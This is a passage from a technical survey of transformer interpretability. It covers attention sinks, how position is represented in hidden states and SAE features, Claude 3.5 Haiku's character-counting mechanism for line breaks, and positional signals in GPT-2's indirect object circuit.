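| None | 0.563 |
| Replace the position vector at position 0 with the next one | 0.017 |
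| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 0 and 1 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position signals at the same point in the model | 0.557 |
| Stop the key matrices from reading the three massive coordinates | 0.367 |
| Stop them from reading three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Erasing the first token's content makes almost no difference to the sink, while replacing its position vector removes nearly all of it. The other rows support the proposed route through the MLP and the key matrices, but the account is incomplete, because a good deal of attention to the first token remains when the researchers remove the query bias or the three coordinates. The causal mask can't be the whole explanation in GPT-2 either, because nearly all of the sink disappeared when position 0 had a different position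 vector, even though it still attended only to itself.

In Llama and Mistral, the BOS token matters more than its position. Ruscio and colleagues placed the BOS token at position 8 and measured how much attention each position received from later tokens in the head that attended to it most. Position 8 received 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. In Llama, an uncommon token at position 0 received less than 0.05. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no BOS token, position 0 received 1.00, so the attention sink is whatever token comes first.

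These figures are the highest values for any head, so 0.92 is not comparable with GPT-2's average of 0.563. In Llama, position 0 still received 0.59 when the BOS token was at position 8, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of less than 0.05 when an uncommon token was at position 0. In Mistral, the BOS token received only 0.27 in its normal place, and the result for an uncommon token is reported only as below 0.40, so it is unclear whether replacing the BOS token weakened the sink.

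This finding is also in some tension with Sun and colleagues' result that 99.8% of Llama-3-8B's vocabulary produces massive activations at position 0. Both could be correct, since Sun and colleagues counted activations rather than attention and used a larger model. The BOS token might work at position 8 because early heads there attend mostly to the token itself, as they do at full stops, but neither study tested this.

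The claim that "the sink is positional" therefore means different things in different models. In GPT-2 it can mean that the position vector for position 0 causes the sink. RoPE adds no such vector, so in Llama-type models it can mean only that the causal mask isolates the first token. Li and colleagues produced a sink at position 10 by isolating the token there. It can't mean that heads in these models attend to position 0 regardless of which token is there, because the attention followed the BOS token to position 8. No single circuit explains all sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without query biases, without MLPs or without any positional encoding still developed them.

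### What could a sink be for?

The most common explanation is that a sink lets a head do almost nothing when no other token is relevant. The softmax forces the head's attention weights to add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere, and attention on the sink has little effect on the head's output. Suppose the sink scores 6 and 100 other tokens score 0, which gives the sink 80% of the attention. If one of the other tokens is relevant and scores 9 instead, that token gets 94% and the sink drops to 5%.

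For this to work, attending to the sink must add little to the residual stream. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang et al., 2025) found that sink tokens do have much shorter value vectors than other tokens, even though their residual vectors are far longer.

Rizwan and colleagues tested the idea by changing what a model had to predict. They trained models of about a million parameters to find a value in a string of mostly irrelevant symbols. When the training loss covered every position, attention to the first token averaged 31.6%, though it varied widely between runs, from 8.9% to 45.5%. When the loss covered only the final answer, the average was 4.9%. Accuracy was about the same (32.0% and 33.3%), though not far above the 25% that a model could get by returning any value in the string. The sink seems to appear when a model must produce an output at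 many positions where it has nothing useful to read.

Heads in larger models can also do without most of their attention connections. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 so that a head could switch off its connection to any token, or to all of them. The model kept only 0.22% of its connections, well under one per query in each head, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. A model can therefore do nearly as well when most heads read nothing at most positions. This doesn't prove that the original heads were idle, because fine-tuning may have moved work from some heads to others.

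Sun and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text. The heads with sinks in their models attended mostly to neighbouring tokens, and putting the leftover attention on the first token kept distant text from interfering. This would explain why sinks nearly disappeared in models they trained only on late positions. Such a model never predicts from a short context, although it isn't obvious why it would need to ignore distant text any less.

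Federico Barbero and colleagues offered a third explanation in 2025, proposing that sinks protect the model from over-mixing. Every attention layer blends the tokens' vectors, and after many layers they could become too similar to tell apart. Attention to a sink adds little to a token's vector, which slows the blending. Sun and colleagues' training results count somewhat against this as the main purpose, because under this proposal sinks should be more useful in longer texts, where each token has more vectors to blend with.

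Li and colleagues' results also bear on over-mixing. They trained 152-million-parameter models that normalized each head's output separately, which weakened the sinks. The hidden states spread over more dimensions (an effective rank of 446 instead of 344), and the loss fell slightly in all four runs. If sinks were needed to keep vectors distinct, weakening them should have had the opposite effect. However, a single enormous vector is enough to lower the effective rank, so the rise may only reflect the disappearance of massive activations.

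A sink could also act as a reference point, because the BOS token's fixed vector is one source of absolute position in RoPE models. A head could still use the sink to do nothing, because the constant the head reads from it can be small.

### Do sinks store information about the whole text?

Some researchers have suggested that sinks gather global information for later tokens to read. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that the causal mask rules this out for a sink at position 0.

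Ruscio and colleagues used a probe to predict the topic of a Wikipedia passage from the hidden state at each position. With four topics, guessing would give 25% accuracy. The probe scored 21.9% at the strongest sinks, which were all in Qwen, and did best, at 41.5%, at positions in Mistral that received almost no attention. These results agree with the argument from the mask, but they are hardly a separate test of it, because position 0 in Qwen can contain only information about the first token.

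A sink at a later position could store information about the text before it, but the topic probe gave only weak evidence of this. With the BOS token at position 8, the probe scored 37% in Llama and 34% in Mistral. These scores look better than chance, but there were only 64 passages, and the probe also scored 31% and 34% with the BOS token at position 0, where the vector is identical in every prompt and can't reveal the topic.

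Zhu and colleagues changed the mask at one layer so that the BOS token could attend to the whole prompt before the model began to generate text. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, this raised average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks from 77.3% to 78.6% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 72.7% to 73.9% in Gemma-3-12B. Later tokens also attended less to the BOS token and more to the prompt. Models can therefore make some use of information placed in the sink, but because the experiment changed the mask, it doesn't show whether they store information there under the normal one.

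### Secondary sinks

Some sinks form only in the middle layers. Wong and colleagues call these secondary sinks. They call a sink primary if it forms in the same early layer as the first-token sink and lasts as long. A model can have several primary sinks. In DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model based on Qwen, they include positions 0, 1 and 2, where the chat template puts its opening markers.

In one long solution to a maths problem, DeepSeek-14B also had secondary sinks at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. These tokens looked ordinary until layer 22, where the MLP gave them very long vectors that pointed almost the same way as the vector at position 0. The model had begun to distinguish such tokens a few layers earlier, since Wong and colleagues could separate future sinks from other uninformative tokens by layer 19.

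Secondary sinks can appear anywhere in the text, at tokens with little meaning. They draw less attention than the first token and last for 2 to 22 layers. A secondary sink is stronger and lasts for more layers when the MLP writes a vector with a larger norm. The sink at position 0 is weakest in the middle layers, where secondary sinks are present, so they may compensate for it, though nobody has tested this by removing either kind.

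Wong and colleagues searched 11 model families and found secondary sinks mainly in Qwen models and models derived from them. CodeLlama has similarly slow RoPE rotations but no secondary sinks, so slow rotation doesn't explain them. Secondary sinks were weak or absent in the small Qwen2 models and more common in the versions with extra mathematical training. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the sinks support reasoning, but they didn't measure whether the sinks affect the models' answers.

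The search method also limits what we can conclude. Wong and colleagues located some sinks by their attention, then found the rest by looking for vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one at position 0. This would miss any sink that points in a different direction. Even a vector with a similarity of 0.95 has a component perpendicular to the position-0 vector that is about 31% of its total length, so secondary sinks could still carry some content.

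### Do gates or learned sinks remove the effect?

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to do nothing, giving them another way should remove the sinks. One option is to multiply a head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. A gate near 0 shrinks the head's output to almost nothing, wherever the head attends.

In Sun and colleagues' 7B models, adding a separate gate for each head reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 6.4%, and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, with no change in perplexity. The share fell this far only when the gate responded to the text and acted on individual heads. It was 31.2% with one gate for all heads at a token, 41.3% with a fixed gate for each head, and 41.1% with a gate that depended only on position. The sink seems to let each head switch itself off in some contexts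 and not in others.

Rizwan and colleagues cite a similar result from a 15-billion-parameter model, in which gates cut the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In their own tiny models, gates lowered it only from 31.6% to 26.1%, which is less than the variation between runs. The gates in those models had an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large model, and were open most of the time, apparently because training was too brief for the heads to learn to close them.

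A learned sink works inside the softmax instead. Each head gets one extra number, c, which competes with the real tokens for attention but has no value vector:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / (exp(c) + Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ))

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), Lai, Xu and colleagues tried this in a 10-billion-parameter model. In some heads the learned sink absorbed most of the spare attention, but in others the first token remained the sink. The first token may still be useful to these heads because its match with each query can vary, whereas c is the same for every query. The learned sink did not consistently improve perplexity, and the final MiniMax design leaves it out.

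That design saves computation by letting each query attend to only a few blocks of text, which a small extra network selects. Lai and colleagues didn't require the network to select the first block, but it learned to do so in every layer and head, and the usual sinks formed. Kimi K3 does have gates in its global layers, but Rizwan and colleagues found no published measurements of its sinks, so nobody outside Moonshot can say whether the gates removed them.

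### How sinks mislead interpretation

Attention maps are easy to misread when a sink is present. A heatmap of GPT-2's deeper heads would show more than half of all attention going to the first word. If that word is "Mary", its large share reflects its position rather than its relevance, since the same word at position 5 would not receive nearly as much attention.

A head also copies less from a sink than the attention weight suggests. Each token's contribution to the head's output is its value vector multiplied by its attention weight. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.90 and "Mary" a weight of 0.06, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 1. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.045 and "Mary" one of length 0.06, so "Mary" contributes more despite receiving one-fifteenth as much attention.

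Removing the sink from the map and rescaling the rest creates a different problem:

| Head | Weight on sink | Weight on "Mary" | Weight on "John" | "Mary" and "John" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

The two heads now look identical, although head B puts 40 times as much weight on "Mary". Head A is nearly inactive on this prompt, and its weight on the sink was the evidence for that. Attention to the sink therefore gives some evidence of whether a head is active, even though it doesn't measure the first token's relevance.

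Deleting the BOS token doesn't get rid of the sink. If Sun and colleagues' vocabulary test is a guide, the new first token will usually develop massive activations of its own. Normalization then hides most of that token's content from later layers. In a prompt that begins with "Mary", this would affect one of the names the researcher wants to trace. The standard indirect object prompts happen to avoid this because they open with words such as "When" or "Then".

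Activation patching can miss the sink, as it missed the positional encoding in Miller and colleagues' hand-built transformer. In a model with a BOS token, the vector at position 0 is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching it has no effect. A researcher could conclude that position 0 doesn't matter for the task, even if many heads depend on it as a default. Setting its keys and values to zero, or blocking attention to it, might disrupt the model badly, as StreamingLLM's results with missing first tokens suggest. But that damage wouldn't show that position 0 holds information about the task.

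The risk is different in models without a BOS token, such as Qwen, because some heads pass on the identity of the first token. If two prompts begin with different words, part of that difference can reach later tokens through the sink, even when the first word is irrelevant to the task.

Removing position 0 from a dataset of hidden states doesn't remove any attention sinks at template markers, full stops and the middle of long texts. This may be why a single direction still dominated the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B after Delisle and Tan removed position 0. Filtering by vector norm would catch more of these sinks, but the filter has to run at every layer because a secondary sink looks like an ordinary token until the layer where it forms.

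## What do representations of position look like in the hidden states?

The token at position 0 often has a hidden state that is easy to tell apart from the others. At other positions, the effect of position is weaker, and in any single text the effect of content obscures it. Averaging the hidden states at each position over many texts reveals it, because the content varies from text to text while the position stays the same.

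### Averaging over texts

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the hidden state of text c at position t into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average hidden state over all texts and positions in one layer. The position part, pos(t), is the average hidden state at position t minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the average hidden state in text c minus μ. The remainder is the hidden state minus μ, pos(t), and ctx(c). The table shows two made-up texts with three tokens each and two coordinates per hidden state.

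| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (3, 5) | (5, 3) | (7, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Text B | (3, 1) | (5, 3) | (7, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Average | (3, 3) | (5, 3) | (7, 3) | (5, 3) |

The overall average is (5, 3), so pos(0) = (3, 3) − (5, 3) = (−2, 0) and ctx(A) = (5, 4) − (5, 3) = (0, 1). The first hidden state of text A is then

(3, 5) = (5, 3) + (−2, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1)

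where the last term is the remainder. In this example position changes only the first coordinate and context only the second, so the two parts are orthogonal (at right angles). The averaging doesn't guarantee this. If the hidden states had only one coordinate, position and context would have to share it.

Song and Zhong applied the method to 6,400 text samples per model. The position parts of successive tokens traced a smooth curve, often a spiral, that took only about ten dimensions to describe. The table gives averages over layers on web text. The last column is the cosine similarity between position and context parts, which would be about 0.1 for random vectors.

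| Model | Positional encoding | Dimensions of the curve | Relative size of position part | Similarity to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Song and Zhong conclude that position and context are nearly orthogonal across models. Their evidence is convincing for GPT-2 and BERT, but BLOOM and Llama 2 score worse on orthogonality than random vectors would, with Llama 2 reaching 0.32 on Wikipedia text. The position part is also much smaller in BLOOM and Llama 2, as expected when the encoding adds nothing to the residual stream.

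The curve needs so few dimensions because it is smooth. Song and Zhong proved that if the similarity between two position vectors changes smoothly with both positions, a few low-frequency waves can approximate all the similarities. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for more than 99% of the similarity pattern. BLOOM produced a smooth curve even from random tokens, so the curve doesn't depend on meaningful text, but it does seem to depend on the training data. In a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained only to add numbers, the ten lowest frequencies explained about half of the pattern. That model was over 99% accurate on numbers like those in its training data but under 20% accurate on shorter ones.

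A smooth curve also favours attention to nearby tokens. If a head's positional score is highest for the current token, the tokens just before it also get high scores because their position vectors are similar. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional score was highest for the current token at 80% or more of positions.

### Is position separate from content?

*Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) cites Gu and colleagues for the opposite conclusion, saying they prove that additive positional encodings are not orthogonal to word embeddings, so no choice of subspaces can separate position from content cleanly. The main text of Gu and colleagues' paper does not contain this proof. It does split the attention score into the four terms described earlier, two of which combine content with position.

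Those cross terms can be large even when content and position are orthogonal, because Q and K transform the vectors before the dot product. Take c = (1, 0) and p = (0, 1). If Q leaves vectors unchanged and K swaps their two coordinates, then Kp = (1, 0) and the content–position term Qc·Kp is 1, the same as c·c. So Gu and colleagues' algebra, which describes what attention can do with a hidden state, doesn't contradict Song and Zhong's measurements of the hidden state itself.

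A better reason to be careful with the claim of orthogonality is that Song and Zhong's context part is an average over a whole text, so it mostly captures the topic. The differences between words within a text, such as "dog" and "bites", are largely in the remainder, which the similarity scores in the table don't cover.

A designer can also build this separation into the model. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained a six-layer masked language model in which 48 of the 768 coordinates hold absolute position and the other 720 hold content. Each attention head computes separate scores for position and content, then adds them together with a learned bias for distance. Only the MLP layers mix position with content, and the model predicts the missing words from the content coordinates alone.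 It did about as well on standard benchmarks as models that don't separate the two.

The model did not need all 48 position coordinates. Two directions accounted for 94.1% of the variance in its position vectors, compared with 23.4% in an otherwise similar model that adds learned position vectors to the content. In deeper layers, the position part came to represent the structure of the document, with tokens from the same sentence close together and tokens from different sentences further apart. This clustering disappeared in a version trained with MLP layers that kept position and content separate.

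They then used probes to find out what each part contained. The table shows how much of the variation in each property the probes explained (R²) in the fifth layer.

| Property | Position coordinates | Content coordinates | RoPE model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Which sentence the token is in | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Progress through the sentence | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

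Even a model with a reserved place for position doesn't store every kind of position there. The low scores for RoPE may not hold for models with a causal mask.

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) looked for separate subspaces in an ordinary model without specifying what they should contain. Their method rotates the hidden states and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It adjusts the rotation until each hidden state has a close neighbour within every block. A block with a single variable, such as the previous token, should contain many near-identical values, whereas a block that mixes two variables should contain many combinations and fewer close matches. The method also merges blocks that remain strongly dependent on each other.

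In the residual stream of GPT-2 small after layer 4, Huang and Hahn found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the topic and the position. For one occurrence of the token "a", the hidden states with the most similar values in the position subspace all came from unrelated texts, at around position 118.

Huang and Hahn tested whether such subspaces matter to the model by patching one at a time in the indirect object task and measuring how far the effect was concentrated in a few of them. Their score runs from 0 for an even spread towards 1 for a single subspace, and they count anything above 0.6 as satisfactory. For the position of the subject ("John" in the earlier example), the score was 0.71 in layer 6 and 0.63 in layer 8. Subspaces they built by grouping SAE features scored 0.61 and 0.73, so the new method did better in only one of the two layers, although its average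 over all five tests was higher. They also chose the best settings using the same tests. Since the method divides the space into orthogonal blocks by design, it can't show that GPT-2 keeps position orthogonal to everything else.

### Position features in sparse autoencoders

Some MLP neurons respond mainly to a token's position, and SAEs find features that do the same. These features are easiest to study at the input to GPT-2's first layer, which is just a token vector plus a position vector, so researchers can test every combination. One SAE for this layer has 24,576 features, of which only about 50 depend strongly on position. Each of these is active over a range of positions. Neighbouring position vectors are so similar that separate features for them would be nearly redundant, and the sparsity penalty discourages that.

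This SAE was trained on texts 128 tokens long. Beyond that length, its position features activate as if the tokens came much earlier in the text. Content features fail too. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" also activates on the token "leep" late in a text. At these positions, the SAE's reconstruction is worse than a random vector of similar norm.

In the encoder formula, a feature is active when its match with the hidden state exceeds a threshold, so position can activate a content feature. Suppose the threshold for the arrow feature is 2, an arrow contributes 3 and "leep" contributes 0.5. During training, the position vectors add between −0.5 and 0.5, so the feature responds only to arrows. The vector for position 600 was never in the training data, so its contribution may fall outside that range. If it adds 2, "leep" scores 2.5 and activates the feature.

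RoPE models may avoid this problem because they add no position vectors to the residual stream. SAEs for Pythia, which uses RoPE, don't seem to break down in the same way. The causal mask leaves some information about absolute position in the stream, but Ruscio and colleagues found that its effect on attention scores fades quickly after the first few dozen tokens. A hidden state at position 600 may therefore look much like one at position 100. This is a reason to expect less trouble, but an SAE still needs to be tested on texts longer than those in its training data.

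Position features exist in RoPE models. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. These "dense" features are hard to name from examples, and researchers have often suspected that they are by-products of training. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of these features from the hidden states and trained a new SAE on the rest, it learned far fewer dense features, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model.

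Some features in the hidden states track position. Across 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, researchers correlated each feature's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. They found features that tracked each distance. Those for sentences and paragraphs were most common before layer 10, while those for the whole text occurred throughout the model. Adding newlines purely as formatting did not reset the paragraph features, so these seem to follow real paragraph breaks. The evidence is correlational, with a cut-off of 0.4, and the researchers did not test whether changing these features affects the model's behavior.

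Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. In most SAEs a feature's activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to describe one quantity that can be positive or negative. If x runs from −3 (early in a sentence) to 3 (late), one feature gives max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x). *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that the best SAE for a single number has one feature if the number is rarely active and two opposite features if it usually is. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations. A researcher who labels the features separately would therefore mistake one quantity in the model for two concepts, "early in the sentence" and "late in the sentence".

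### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

A model sometimes needs to track position in characters. To predict where a line ends in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or source code, it needs the number of characters since the last newline. The token count doesn't give this because tokens vary in length. Song and Zhong's position part would miss this character count, because lines begin at different token positions in different texts and the effect averages out.

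*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. In one prompt, with lines of up to 50 characters, the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line (archival version, 2026). If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits.

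The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. A linear probe could recover the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. Haiku doesn't store the count as a single number along one direction, although the probe result would also fit a model that did.

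When the researchers averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisted curve resembling a helix. Six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. They call the curve a manifold, which here means that a single number, the count, specifies each point on it. Ten features from an SAE variant cover the curve in overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters, much as place cells in the brain cover a space. The ranges widen as the count grows, and two or three features are active at a time.

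A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable and all the vectors at a similar length. Giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. On a straight line, keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish would make the vector for 150 very long, and normalization would then squeeze the larger counts together.

The bending has a side effect that the researchers call ringing. Suppose 150 counts lie on a closed loop in five dimensions, built from a constant and two waves of equal weight. The similarity between two counts that are an angle x apart on the loop is

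(1 + 2cos x + 2cos 2x) / 5

The similarity between the vectors for two counts is 1 when the counts are identical, 0 when they are 30 apart, and about −0.25 when they are 44 apart. It then rises to 0.2 for counts on opposite sides of the loop. Haiku's count vectors show the same kind of pattern, so two of them can be moderately similar even when their counts aren't close.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the count subspace at one early layer raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum prompt, the researchers then replaced the average vector for the true count with that for another count c:

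a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this at three adjacent early layers for the last two tokens, and adjusted the count for the second-to-last token to match. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku predicted a newline.

Several attention heads together compute the character count of a line. A head in the first layer uses the last newline as an attention sink, attending only to it for the first few tokens of a line and then spreading its attention over recent tokens. The switch point gives a rough token count, which the head converts at about four characters per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. One of these heads attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight. Each head's output is nearly a straight line, but the heads switch at different points, so their sum is curved. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with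 an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Comparing the count with the line width

To predict a line break, the model also needs the line width, which it represents at the newline tokens on a similar curve. "Boundary heads" compare the two. A simplified version with a single circle shows how. Let the count i be the vector (cos iθ, sin iθ) and the width k be (cos kθ, sin kθ). If the head's query and key matrices rotate the count forward by ε steps, the score is

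cos((k − i − ε)θ)

which is highest when the count is ε characters short of the width. With ε = 5, the head attends most strongly to the newline at 45 characters in a 50-character line and at 95 in a 100-character line. This is the same algebra as in RoPE, except that the head has learned the rotation and applies it to character counts instead of token positions. With a single number for each quantity, the head could only multiply them. The product i × k keeps growing with the count, so it has no peak near the end of the line.

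A single boundary head can't precisely distinguish how many characters are left in the line. One of Haiku's heads, for example, produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the values in the relevant range. Two dimensions account for 92% of the variance in this signal, and changing the signal in those dimensions also changed the model's prediction of a newline.

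Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word are represented in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary in three dimensions distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The mechanism also predicts that the string "@@" can make the newline prediction fail. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in listings of code changes, where it marks a new starting point for the line. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly code symbols and delimiters such as ">>"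 and "||", and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads were generally more disruptive.

Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty about the count, or what happens when the next word has several tokens. They relied on features to explain the choice of the word itself and found no geometric description of it.

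### Do open models have the same curve?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the analysis on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Accuracy is the share of line breaks a model predicted correctly, and the variance in the last column is that of the average vectors for each count.

| Model | Accuracy | Layer with the best probe | R² of probe | Variance in three dimensions |
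|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |

GPT-2 models reached only 12.3% to 19.7% accuracy. The largest did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size isn't the deciding factor. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more. GPT-2's curve was also less regular.

Like Haiku, the stronger models had a smooth, ordered curve and features that peaked at particular counts. Unlike Haiku, no model had its clearest curve in the first two layers, and three dimensions captured nearly as much of the variation as six did in Haiku. Llama-3.1-8B's curve completed one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. This may reflect the test more than the model, because the main directions of variation in any smooth curve tend to be waves that fit the length of the data.

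Because T-Tech used a single line width, its probe results can't distinguish the number of characters so far from the distance to the end of the line. In a 150-character line, 60 characters so far always means 90 left. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width and could separate the two. T-Tech also didn't intervene on the models to test whether they use the information.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, provide more direct evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a small set of added weights to move the model's count vectors towards an ideal helix, without training it on where lines should end. The average error in its line breaks fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying the improved geometry into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the improvement must also depend on something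 else the training changed.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked the curve as it formed in a small transformer trained on synthetic text with one line width. The curve appeared fairly abruptly, when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve approached its final shape. This supports the view that the model comes to depend on the curve, at least when it has little else to learn.

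### What a list of features misses

An interpretation of Haiku based only on features would list ten entries, such as "35 to 55 characters" and "45 to 65 characters". These are accurate, and together they reproduce the curve well. But the list doesn't show that the features are ordered, that neighbouring ones point in similar directions, or that a count of 50 is a point between two of them rather than a mixture of two concepts. Deleting one feature would probably distort the count over part of the line rather than remove a concept, because the neighbouring features would still be active.

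Describing position as a list of features also makes the computation look more complicated than it is. With ten features for the count and ten for the width, explaining a boundary head can involve up to 100 interactions, whereas on the curve the head performs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". Features can also split in ways that hide the variable they share. Haiku has three features that are active at roughly 20 to 45 characters: one at all line widths, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

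Feature labels based on examples can miss that a feature tracks a count. Gurnee and colleagues initially saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after plotting their activity against the character count. T-Tech found that automatic labels for Llama and Gemma features often sounded plausible but omitted the features' role in tracking position.

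Even so, the features led Gurnee and colleagues to the curve. They first tried probing and patching without features and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width. Dictionaries of different sizes also divided the curve into similar ranges, so the division isn't arbitrary. Drawing the curve requires knowing which variable to plot, which is much harder for a concept less obvious than a character count. Huang and Hahn's method can find a subspace without a named variable, but they started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, and Haiku's curve takes up only six.

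## When a model looks something up by position, what kind of position does it use?

A token's position can mean its token index (its count from the start of the text), its distance from the current token, or its ordinal position (its place in a list of meaningful items, such as "second name"). A head that seems to use position could be using any of the three, and they usually change together in prompts from a single template. The table gives all three for the first "John" in four versions of the indirect object sentence, with distance measured from the second "John".

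| Sentence up to the second "John" | Token index | Distance | Ordinal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John | 3 | 6 | Second name |
| After the lunch, Mary and John went to the store, John | 6 | 6 | Second name |
| When Mary and John went to the big new store, John | 3 | 8 | Second name |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John | 1 | 8 | First name |

Swapping the two names, the usual test, takes the first sentence to the last and changes all three at once.

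### The position signal in the indirect object circuit

In GPT-2's circuit for this task, the S-inhibition heads steer the name mover heads away from "John". Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads use two signals. A token signal identifies the name to avoid, and a position signal identifies the place to avoid, whatever name is there. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. For example, putting random names in the same places keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. The table shows the resulting logit difference between the right and wrong names.

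| Token signal | Position signal kept | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed. T is defined the same way for the token signal, and is 0 when the names are random. The position signal counts for more than twice as much as the token signal. Reversing the position signal alone makes GPT-2 rank the wrong name above the right one, but reversing the token signal alone does not.

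Wang and colleagues also patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings, which shift every name but keep the two Johns the same distance apart. The logit difference barely changed (from 3.56 to 3.57), so the signal isn't a token index. They expect it to be mostly a relative pointer, the distance from the second "John" back to the first, but say they don't have a complete answer. An ordinal signal would give the same result, because a longer opening doesn't change which name comes second.

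Neel Nanda argues for the ordinal reading in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*. Crediting Alexandre Variengien, Nanda reports that the signal can be patched between templates in which the names have different token positions. This suggests that GPT-2 has "emergent positional embeddings", codes such as "second name in the sentence" that the model computes itself. Such a code would be efficient, since one bit is enough to specify which of two names to avoid, while identifying the name means choosing among hundreds. However, Nanda gives no figures for the patching, and the result favours ordinal position over distance only if the templates also differed in the distance between the two Johns. The last two sentences in the first table would make a better test because the distance is 8 in both, so patching a pure distance signal between them would change nothing.

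Nanda also ran a quick experiment with Wes Gurnee, giving GPT-2 small a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. They trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 3 to predict, from a word's last token, the word's place among the seven. Even among tokens at the same position, the probe tended to predict the right place, most clearly for the first few words. Nanda suggests that heads count from a nearby anchor such as a full stop, so small counts are easier to distinguish than large ones. As Nanda points out, token position and the space that begins most words could have partly helped the probe, and the experiment didn't test whether GPT-2 uses information about a word's place.

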